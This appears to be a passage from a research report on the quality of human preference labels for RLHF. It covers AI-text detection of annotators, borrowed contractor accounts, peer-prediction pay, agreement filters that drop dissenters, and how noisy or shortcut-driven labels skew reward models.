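Scale's supervisors in the Google program used ZeroGPT to look for chatbot text, according to Landymore. Instructions for people who review the work of OpenAI's contractors prohibit AI detectors. "They are not reliable," according to one document, which names GPTZero, another detector. The reviewers rely on their own judgment and look for repeated words, characteristic punctuation and very fast work.

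Neither Scale nor OpenAI's vendors have published error rates, but researchers have tested AI detectors independently. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) tried seven detectors, including ZeroGPT and GPTZero, on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors attributed 61.3% of the essays to AI, but they made few such errors on essays by American schoolchildren. A platform that removed people on this evidence would mainly remove annotators who write English as a second language, and the dataset would lose their preferences.

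Some detectors have improved since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) found that the commercial detector Pangram very rarely mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text, even in passages of under 50 words. Older tools and free ones did much worse. Because detectors vary this much, a platform needs to know the error rate of the one it uses on text from its own annotators.

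Even a good detector can produce many false accusations when cheating is rare. If 1% of 10,000 written explanations came from a chatbot, a detector that catches 90% of chatbot text and wrongly flags 1% of human text would correctly flag 90 explanations and wrongly flag 99. An honest annotator who wrote 200 explanations would have an 87% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors were independent. Removing people after a single flag would therefore be unfair. Reviewers on OpenAI projects are instructed to consider the overall pattern rather than one clue.

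The same instructions forbid reviewers from telling annotators why they suspect AI, because the explanation would help cheaters hide. The rule makes sense as security, but it also makes false accusations harder to contest, and mistakes happen. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) relays a Business Insider report on exposed company files, some of which labeled contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned."

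Researchers who hire crowd workers make similar guesses. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers with experience of collecting free text said they had seen chatbot answers. Of those 44, 64% mentioned an AI-like writing style, the most common evidence.

Text detectors cannot check preference labels at all, because the labels contain no text. If an annotator pastes two responses into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends, the platform receives the same choice it would get from a careful reader. The platform can ask for a written explanation and analyze it, or look for signs of copying, but Xu and Malkin found that technical barriers create other problems. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected chatbot use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to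 a question about data policy.

### Borrowed accounts

To see how the trade in Outlier accounts works, one of AlgorithmWatch's undercover reporters posed as a Spanish resident in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 people. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an account in the reporter's name using a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home in another country. The reporter stopped when Outlier's system required photo ID.

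Another seller offered an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. He charged $70, then another $30 for an extra tool, demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. Some sellers on the black market therefore defraud their customers, so the number of advertisements is an unreliable measure of the number of working accounts.

Other evidence suggests that some of the trade is real. The reporters advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, and six people from Kenya replied. One said that the owner of a Canadian account gave him half. Another said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that its checks catch people. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it checks identities and uses behavioral signals to detect fraud.

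The work may be good. The man with the Canadian account said that people get suspended for poor work, and that he had avoided this because his was better. But a developer that balanced its annotators by country would still count his labels as Canadian.

Borrowed accounts also weaken the threat of removal. In the earlier example of a $2 comparison, an annotator with an account worth $1,500 had no reason to take shortcuts if the chance of removal exceeded 2% an hour. If a replacement account costs $100, the chance would have to exceed 30% an hour.

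Shared and duplicate accounts can also distort quality checks. Suppose two careful people share an account and both see the same pair of responses. If each prefers the more popular response 80% of the time, their answers will match in 68% of cases, whereas one careful person might repeat 95% of their own answers. The account would look careless even though both people worked hard. If one person has several accounts, a developer would mistake the agreement between those accounts for independent confirmation.

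### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction is designed to reward honest work without gold questions or experts. It compares annotators' answers with one another, without rewarding agreement that takes no effort.

In an invented example, annotators mark chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, and 90% of the answers are safe. Careful annotators are right 80% of the time, so two of them agree on 68% of items. A lazy annotator who marks everything as safe without reading it matches a careful colleague 74% of the time, because that is how often the colleague says "safe" (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Paying for simple agreement would therefore reward the lazy annotator more than the careful ones.

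Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved this problem with a subtraction:

Score = agreement on a shared item − agreement expected by chance

The platform estimates chance agreement by comparing the two annotators' answers on unrelated items. If they agree as often on unrelated items as on the same item, their agreement can't have come from the content.

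| First annotator | Second annotator | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on unrelated items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 68% | 61.5% | 6.5 points |
| Marks everything safe | Careful | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Marks everything safe | Marks everything safe | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | Careful | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In preference labeling, a platform can randomize which side each response appears on, so chance agreement is 50%. Two careful annotators who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would then agree on 68% of comparisons and score 18 points, the amount by which their agreement exceeds chance.

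Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, under this rule, if everyone else works carefully and reports honestly, each annotator does best by doing the same, as long as the payment is large enough to cover the effort. They also prove that no other equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, pays any annotator more. The second result matters because many earlier schemes paid people at least as much for all agreeing on a meaningless answer as for honest work.

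The proof assumes that each item has one correct answer out of two possible ones, though nobody knows which it is. It also assumes that careful annotators are right more often than not, that their mistakes are independent, and that someone who makes no effort learns nothing about the item.

Preference data violates the first assumption whenever people have different tastes. If 80% of colleagues prefer A on a pair, an annotator who prefers B scores an average of −30 points for an honest answer and +30 for a false one, after 50% is subtracted for chance. The rule still pays annotators who know their opinion is unusual to predict their colleagues' answers.

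In *Carrot and Stick* (2024), Yiling Chen, Shi Feng and Fang-Yi Yu designed a version for comparisons, including those used in RLHF. One annotator compares responses A and B, a second compares B and C, and a third compares A and C. If the first annotator chooses A, they earn a bonus when the second chooses C and pay a penalty when the third chooses C. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A, so the honest answer earns more on average.

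This version needs only one comparison from each annotator, and items don't all need a correct answer. It assumes that the ranking is consistent, so that a response that usually beats another is also more likely to beat any third one. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that answering honestly is then an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. They tested the payments on two real datasets, but did not pay annotators to compare model outputs.

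### When annotators share a shortcut

Peer prediction works badly if the responses have a feature that is easy to judge and looks the same to every annotator. Suppose two annotators always choose the longer response, which appears on either side at random. They agree on 100% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones, so they score 50 points under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. The two careful annotators score only 18. If the longer response is better half the time, a careful annotator whose colleagues all use the shortcut scores zero.

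The result is almost the same if both annotators consult the same chatbot. If it recommends the same response to both 95% of the time, they score 45 points. This can happen without the annotators planning it or knowing about each other, as long as they use the same popular product. The payment rule then rewards the chatbot's consistency as if it were human care.

The three-way version has the same weakness, because length also produces a consistent ranking. If all orderings of the three responses by length are equally likely, annotators who pick the longer one score 33 points on average, while careful annotators who are right 80% of the time score 12.

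None of this contradicts the proofs, which assume that annotators share no signal they can get with little effort. But length and chatbots both provide one. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown (2016) found that a buyer who can verify some of the work may need to check less of it if pay depends only on those checks than if it also depends on peer prediction. For preference data, though, someone still has to supply the trusted answers.

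A promising fix is to subtract the chatbot's influence as well. In *Evaluating LLM-Corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Yichi Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that the buyer collect its own chatbot labels and then measure how much annotators agree beyond what those labels explain.

If the score is calculated only from pairs on which the chatbot recommends A, for example, two annotators who copy it will always choose A. They agree on 100% of both shared and unrelated pairs, so their score falls from 50 to zero. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent of theirs, two careful annotators will agree on 68% of shared pairs and about 56% of unrelated ones, which leaves them a score of about 12.

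A platform could treat length the same way, by comparing only pairs in which the longer response is on the same side, but it has to know which shortcut to look for. Annotators who use a different chatbot, or who all favor tidy formatting, would still earn a positive score. Zhang and colleagues found that their method detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets, but a platform would still have to find out whether annotators adapt once their pay depends on the score.

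### Annotators who want to change the model

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worst one, to sabotage the training rather than to save time. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

Liu and colleagues distinguish their model, in which annotators save effort, from that of Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan (2024), in which annotators know what they prefer but misreport it to pull the developer's combined result toward their own interests.

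Exaggeration is the simplest example. Suppose ten annotators rate how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and the developer takes the average. Nine say 50, and the tenth thinks it should be 60. An honest answer raises the average only to 51, while an answer of 100 raises it to 55. A binary preference label leaves less room for exaggeration, but the tenth annotator could still choose a refusal on pairs where they thought the other response was slightly better.

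Better pay and longer time limits may lead tired annotators to read more carefully, but they do little about people who already read carefully because they want to influence the model. Such an annotator can pass most checks by answering obvious gold questions correctly and giving the same false answer whenever a disputed pair is repeated. Someone who always picks the worse response is easier to catch, because they will fail gold questions and, with a careful partner who is right 80% of the time, score about −30 points under peer prediction.

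Developers can also change how they combine the answers. If they take the median of the ten ratings in the example, it stays at 50 whatever the tenth annotator says, so exaggerating gains that annotator nothing. Hao and Duan instead adjust each annotator's weight over time according to how accurate that annotator's feedback turns out to be, and show that this can make honesty the best strategy. Their method needs later evidence of accuracy, which is hard to obtain for matters of taste.

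Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single strategic annotator can make existing methods go badly wrong. They also prove that any method that completely removes the incentive to misreport must, in the worst case, produce a model that serves people much less well than the best possible one. This worst-case loss grows with the number of people whose preferences the method combines.

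## Which judgments survive agreement filters

An agreement filter drops labels or annotators that differ too often from a majority, a reviewer or an expert. In a hypothetical case, a platform removes anyone whose labels match the majority answer less than 75% of the time. On 70% of the response pairs, every careful annotator chooses the majority answer 95% of the time. The other 30% involve something people disagree about, such as how blunt a chatbot should be. On those pairs, a minority always prefers one response, and the other careful annotators prefer the alternative.

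| Annotator | Calculation | Match with majority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the majority view | 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 100% | 96.5% | Stays |
| Careful, holds the minority view | 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 0% | 66.5% | Removed |
| Shares the majority view, guesses on 40% of pairs | 0.6 × 96.5% + 0.4 × 50% | 77.9% | Stays |

The platform removes the careful dissenter while keeping the careless annotator. The dissenter could have stayed by flipping a coin on the divisive pairs, which would have raised their score to 81.5%.

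The platform's statistics would still show an improvement. Suppose the pool contains seven careful annotators who share the majority view, two careful dissenters and one careless annotator. Removing the dissenters raises average agreement from 89% to 94%, although the average commitment share falls slightly, from 0.96 to 0.95. Support for the majority answer on the divisive pairs rises from 78% to 97.5%.

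Several studies have measured disagreement directly in preference data. Evidence on what filters remove is thinner, because developers rarely release the labels they discard.

### Four sources of disagreement

Annotators may disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, because one knows something the others don't, or because someone was careless or has no settled preference.

Differences in taste and values are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in Nvidia's HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences. They read samples of the disputed pairs and often found more than one cause. The responses' level of detail played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs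 and 44% of the sampled HelpSteer2 pairs. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant, played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects annotators' individual preferences rather than mistakes, but their method could easily miss carelessness. If an annotator chose at random between a long answer and a short one, a researcher reading the pair later could reasonably attribute the disagreement to length.

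When annotators differ in knowledge, the majority may be wrong. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early preference data and reports that annotators often preferred responses containing links that did not work. Anyone who clicked the links and marked those responses down would have had good reason to disagree with colleagues.

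Occasional mistakes are easier to handle if enough people judge each item. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotators, because a lone dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button. It cites an estimate that two people making a random mistake on the same item might be 100 times less likely than one person doing so. This reasoning fails when many annotators are careless. If four annotators each guess on 40% of items, and so get about 20% wrong, exactly one will be wrong on 41% of items and exactly two on 15%.

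### Unsettled preferences in PRISM

PRISM is a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. Some people scored the same exchange, or a very similar one, more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such pairs of ratings, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The 44 cases mentioned earlier come from this group.

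The researchers sorted these cases mainly by content. They assumed that nobody could have a strong view about a routine greeting or a correct answer on geocaching, so when a person gave the same reply very different scores, they attributed this to having no preference. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a preference formed on the spot, because the person may have found the answer balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases suggested confusion or inattention, including one in which a reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1. Only one case looked like a genuine view that had not yet settled.

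The finding that 57% of these cases reflected no preference is therefore weak evidence about preference labels in general. The researchers started with inconsistent ratings and inferred the reasons without asking the annotators. Someone who wasn't paying attention could also have given a greeting three different scores. And an annotator who lowers an answer's score from 87 to 54 may still prefer it to the alternative.

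Asking annotators the same questions again can still correct the worst mistake in the invented example. If careful annotators repeat 95% of their answers, the dissenter will score 95% and the careless annotator 77%. This method is much worse at distinguishing careless annotators from those with no settled preference.

| Source of disagreement | Answer when the pair reappears | Another useful clue |
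|---|---|---|
| Different values | Usually the same | Similar choices on related pairs |
| Different knowledge | Usually the same | A source or specialist can settle the dispute |
| Carelessness | Often different, unless the annotator uses a shortcut | Mistakes on obvious pairs too |
| No settled preference | Often different | Good answers on obvious pairs, but choices that change with wording or context |

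Rewording a prompt can show that some of an annotator's views are unsettled. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's scores for prompts with the same meaning in PluriHarms, a dataset of human ratings of how harmful prompts are. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

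A platform can also ask annotators how sure they are. *PADMÉ* (2026) had three people judge each of 150 pairs and rate their own confidence. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha was 0.545 on pairs where all three felt certain and 0.270 on the rest. Some disagreement therefore comes from uncertainty, but people who felt certain still disagreed fairly often.

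In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. They seem to have been hesitating over a hard choice, but an agreement filter would count their disagreement against them just as it would a random click.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose annotators in 2022

OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. The researchers also graded candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts and asked them which cultural groups and topics they felt able to judge. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, so the cutoff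 was less mechanical than the one in the invented case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that even after this screening, the annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

OpenAI also changed its standard during the project, telling annotators to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who always marked down false but useful answers could have been wrong under the first instruction and right under the second.

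Anthropic decided not to filter annotators by agreement. Bai and colleagues looked for people who wrote well and held varied, sophisticated conversations with the model, expecting them to judge its answers well too. They largely let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that diverse data would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Only later did the researchers compare the annotators' labels with their own and find the 63% agreement mentioned earlier.

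This choice protected dissenters, but it did not make the annotators representative. Anthropic invited only US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, and before it chose whom to keep, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. It also dropped every comparison in which the annotator expressed only the weakest preference. OpenAI's group was similarly narrow. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey, 75% were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

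### What developers have disclosed since

The more detailed accounts since 2022 come mostly from public datasets. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, 70 full-time annotators had their work inspected in batches, and each batch needed at least 90% agreement to be accepted. Agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. Early disputes included how a chatbot should discuss marijuana legalization and gun control, and the researchers blamed overly simple criteria. Agreement could have risen because better criteria cleared up real confusion, because annotators learned which political answers the reviewers would accept, or both.

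According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judge each pair, and Nvidia keeps the three labels that agree most closely. If those three still differ widely, Nvidia drops the pair as too subjective or badly judged. An earlier Nvidia release, HelpSteer2, also left out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues could study those pairs only because they had access to the full set.

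With five annotators and only two possible answers, at least three people must always agree. Keeping the closest three judgments would make every pair look unanimous, even after a 3–2 split. Nvidia's scale also records the strength of each preference, so its filter has a less extreme effect, but the effect still shows in the data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test on HelpSteer3 that predicted one annotator's choice from the judgments of others. The predictions were always right when the others' judgments gave medium or strong evidence, and right about 96% of the time when the evidence was weak. The paper warns that this does not imply universal agreement.

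*HPSv3* (2025), which covers preferences between images, may use the strictest published filter. To qualify, annotators had to match at least 16 of 20 reference answers from professional artists, whose own agreement rate was 80%. An artist with an 80% chance of matching each reference answer would fail this test 37% of the time. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and training used only pairs with more than 95% agreement. If that figure is the share of people who chose the same image, one dissenter was enough to exclude a pair, even among 19 people.

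Some filters do remove mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used reward models to decide which recorded preferences to keep and which to reverse. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the kept preferences and 92% of the reversals. They agreed with only 57–61% of the reversals when the filter was a single older reward model, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Such checks can confirm that a reversal matches most people's judgment, but not that the original annotator was careless.

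Combining labels can help too. In Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. In the same study, low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still improved the reward model, which is a reason not to discard weak preferences automatically.

### When removing a dissenter is an error

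Whether any of these filters is a mistake depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have: extending the developer's judgment, supplying evidence, or holding authority of their own.

| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | What removing a dissenter does |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension of the developer's judgment | Removes someone who misunderstands what the developer wants |
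| Is the stated dose of a drug correct? | Evidence about a fact | May remove the only person who knows the answer |
| Is it offensive to repeat a song's lyrics? | Evidence about a community's views | Makes the community look more united than it is |
| Should the chatbot take a side on a political controversy? | Authority as a representative group | Takes a vote away from part of the public |

By this standard, OpenAI's screening largely made sense, because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne classes Anthropic's approach as evidence, and its decision not to filter by agreement fits that category. He also finds inconsistencies in both approaches. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they could judge, which suggests it wanted independent evidence. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its annotators on Slack, which may have pulled their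 judgments toward the researchers' own.

Agreement is a sensible check on factual questions only if most annotators can work out the answer. Judgments of harm are harder to check this way, because the people a statement targets may recognize harm that others miss. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites research suggesting that the majority may be systematically wrong when the targeted group is a minority of the annotators.

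The case for annotators' authority has stricter conditions. Coyne does not think a single annotator has any authority over a chatbot, but a group may have some if its members are representative and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Keeping a few dissenters in a pool of freelancers meets neither condition. It is worse for a developer to remove people for disagreeing and then call the result the public's choice, because this shifts responsibility onto people who never had the power to decide.

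There are also good arguments for the developer's control. Coyne accepts that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product responds, and that leaving decisions with the company makes it clear who is responsible for harm. He recommends separate labeling processes for separate questions. This would require more annotators and more computing power, and someone would still have to decide how much each answer counts.

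Asking annotators about each quality separately can reduce disagreement without removing anyone. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, argues that high agreement scores require eliminating people or labels that diverge. The *Safe RLHF* result suggests that this claim is too strong, because some of the disagreement came from asking for a single overall preference.

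### Who labels and what they say

The choice of annotators changes the labels. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. People within each group also disagreed widely, so balancing an annotator pool by demographic group would preserve only some of the variety in ratings.

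The researchers then trained models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in several ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote. It also left more data, 5,475 ratings instead of one result for each of 1,761 answers, so the dissent may not account for the whole benefit. Raters disagreed on roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring full consensus would have kept only about 260.

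Instructions and layout can affect labels as much as the choice of annotators. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment with five designs for the same labeling task. Across the designs, the share of items marked as offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share marked as hate speech from 27% to 34%.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found a larger effect in preference data. They asked 33 graduate students to judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset twice, once by comparing the two responses and once by rating each separately. A student's two judgments gave the same preference 60% of the time, while two different students who compared the same pair agreed 59% of the time.

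Few pairs were ambiguous in both formats (overlap score 0.25), so a developer that removes "ambiguous" pairs would remove mostly different ones depending on the format. In the comparison format, removing them also raised kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.43 to 0.72, although no student had judged any pair more carefully.

Evidence on country restrictions is much weaker. Bai and colleagues tried international workers on Mechanical Turk and thought their work was considerably worse, but they relied on spot checks rather than a systematic study. No published experiment seems to have given the same preference pairs to annotators with and without a country restriction.

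Pay affects how much each person contributes. Anthropic found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, a freelance site where it could pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers, whom it paid per task, worked much faster and supplied about 80% of its datasets. The two sites differ in other ways, so pay was probably not the only reason for the difference. But when a developer gives every label equal weight, the fastest annotators have the most influence, even if nobody is removed for disagreeing.

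### Keeping individual judgments

A developer can keep each person's labels and decide later how to combine them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* compares this to a court that issues a binding ruling by majority vote but also publishes the dissenting opinions. The extra storage costs almost nothing, but the developer has to record which annotator gave each label, which makes privacy harder to protect.

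In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, for example one in which half the members belong to the group that a comment targets, and the system combines the jurors' predicted labels. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to choose juries for judging toxic comments, the practitioners' choices changed 14% of the classifications. The developer still chooses the jury, but has to do so openly.

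Models of individual annotators work least well for dissenters, the people they most need to represent. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of text ratings and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others. Errors were not significantly larger for people who had supplied fewer ratings, so collecting more labels from each dissenter may not solve the problem. The study did not separate principled dissent from carelessness, so some of the extra error may come from annotators who guessed, since random ratings can't be predicted.

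Another approach represents the reward for a response as a range instead of a single number. Zhang and colleagues trained such reward models on every annotator's labels, and the models were better than standard ones at recognizing pairs of responses that divide people. Ordinary reward models still predicted confident preferences on divisive pairs, even when trained on all the labels. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) finds that few papers have tried to go further and train a chatbot whose answers reflect the spread of human views.

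*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the agreement filter. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps only the group's labels that conflict with a general reward model, which are between a third and a half of the data. This raises the share of labels that reflect the group's distinctive preferences, but it also raises the share that are mistakes. Suppose a minority annotator in the opening example guesses on 40 of 100 pairs, and the general model always predicts the majority answer. The reversed filter keeps about 40 labels, and half of them are guesses.

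Survey researchers often give more weight to groups that are underrepresented in a sample, and Eckman and colleagues suggest doing the same with labels. Weighting works only if some members of the group remain, so it can't help in the opening example once the platform has removed both dissenters.

### How many people should judge each item

All of these methods need several judgments of the same item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes Google research on how to divide a budget between more items and more people per item. The researchers built a simulator from datasets on topics such as toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the people per item from 1 to 500, then checked how reliably two models could be told apart with each combination.

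The usual one to five people per item were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten. When the goal was only to measure how well a model matched the majority answer, adding items generally helped more than adding people. With the right balance of items and people, about 1,000 judgments in total could be enough. However, the study was about evaluation, and a training set has to cover many more situations than a benchmark.

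Suppose 20% of people hold a minority view on a pair. Three randomly chosen annotators will include nobody with that view 51% of the time, while ten will include nobody with it 11% of the time. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per label, ten judgments on each of 10,000 pairs would cost $100,000 to $1 million, compared with $30,000 to $300,000 for three. A developer could save money by starting with three annotators and adding seven only when the first three disagree, but would then miss the minority view on the 51% of such pairs where the first three all hold the majority view.

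## How distorted labels change the reward model and the trained model

Random guesses by annotators mostly shrink the differences between the scores a reward model gives to different responses. A shortcut that many annotators share can lead the model to reward the wrong thing, and reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the mistake. The evidence comes from mathematics, experiments that add artificial errors to preference data, and tests of finished reward models. No published study seems to trace how a change in annotators' pay or deadlines affects a trained model.

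### Coin flips and shortcuts

In a hypothetical pair of responses, the shorter one is better, and careful annotators choose it 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39.

If 30% of the labels are coin flips, the recorded rate falls to 71% and the gap to 0.90, so the reward model is less confident but still ranks the responses correctly. If 30% instead follow the rule "choose the longer response," the rate falls to 56% and the gap to 0.24.

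| Careless share of labels | Coin flips: rate for better response | Coin flips: score gap | "Choose the longer": rate for better response | "Choose the longer": score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 71% | 0.90 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 40% | 68% | 0.75 | 48% | −0.08 |
| 60% | 62% | 0.49 | 32% | −0.75 |

Once more than 37.5% of labels follow the shortcut, the reward model scores the worse response higher. Random labels can't reverse the ranking, because any mixture of 80% and 50% stays above 50%.

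A developer can compensate for labels chosen at random by buying more labels. On close calls, it needs roughly 1/η² times as many, where η is the commitment share, or about twice as many at 0.7 and 25 times as many at 0.2. But if 40% of labels follow the shortcut, buying more makes the majority more likely to favor the worse response, from about 90% of the time with 1,000 labels to almost always with 10,000.

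The reward model's ranking of two responses reverses more easily when they are close in quality. If careful annotators prefer the better response only 60% of the time, the ranking reverses once more than a sixth of the labels come from a shortcut that always favors the worse response. Annotators on a piece rate gain the most from shortcuts on long and difficult pairs, so many reversals could occur on those pairs.

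The error also spreads to new responses. Suppose that the longer response is better in half of a dataset's comparisons, and 30% of labels follow the shortcut. The share of labels that favor the better response then rises from 80% to 86% when that response is longer and falls to 56% when it is shorter. A reward model can fit both rates exactly by giving a response 1.03 points for being better and 0.79 for being longer. It will then predict that people prefer the longer of two equally good responses 69% of the time, although careful annotators don't care about length.

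The labeling form can contribute to both kinds of error. Yeh and colleagues examined pairs in Anthropic's dataset in which their own annotators considered both responses bad, often because both gave harmful advice or misinformation. Without a "both are bad" option, the original annotators had to choose at random or rely on a minor detail. If many of them relied on the same detail, such as a polite tone, the reward model could learn to reward politeness in harmful advice.

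### Experiments with random errors

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how random errors in preference labels affect the trained model. They used DPO to train a small language model to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. A larger reward model supplied the correct preferences, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. They then counted how often the reward model preferred the small model's responses from after DPO to those from before it.

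When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

A coin flip is right half the time, so an error rate of 30% corresponds to a commitment share of 0.4, and 45% to 0.1. A developer could therefore see a model improve even though annotators had judged only a tenth of the items carefully, and that improvement would be a poor reason to trust the labels.

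The model had 770 million parameters and is now very old. Im and Li (2025) ran similar tests on newer Llama 3 models, using DPO and two related methods, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They reversed up to half of the training labels and trained the models to distinguish statements that express a certain trait from statements that do not.

Label errors reduced accuracy less when a model's internal representations clearly separated the two kinds of statement. The models tolerated more errors when learning to recognize a willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between agents that cannot communicate) than a desire to remove safety precautions. The smallest model was the least tolerant of errors for both traits. Im and Li show that for poorly separated data, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate.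 When the errors come from coin flips, 1 − 2ε equals the commitment share η, so this is the same 1/η² growth as before.

Both studies support the view that training can still work when annotators make many random, careless errors. Gao and colleagues tested three types of error, including one that was more common on close calls, and found that all three did similar harm at the same error rate. But none of the errors favored a visible feature such as length, and Im and Li's main result assumes that errors are independent.

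### When annotators make the same mistakes

Annotators on one project share instructions, deadlines and sometimes a favorite chatbot, so their errors may not be independent. If every two labels have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), then n labels carry as much information about an average as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between labels, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 99 independent ones, and a million carry as much as just under 100. Such a correlation would be very hard to notice. If annotators choose the longer response half the time overall, two labels would agree about length 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. A developer who assumed independence would calculate a margin of error of about one percentage point for that share, but the actual margin would be about ten.

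In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful working conditions could lead annotators to make the same errors. Annotators who spend weeks reading about abuse or self-harm might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort over ones that ask questions or suggest professional help. This could happen if workers move between content moderation and preference labeling, or if the preference tasks contain distressing material.

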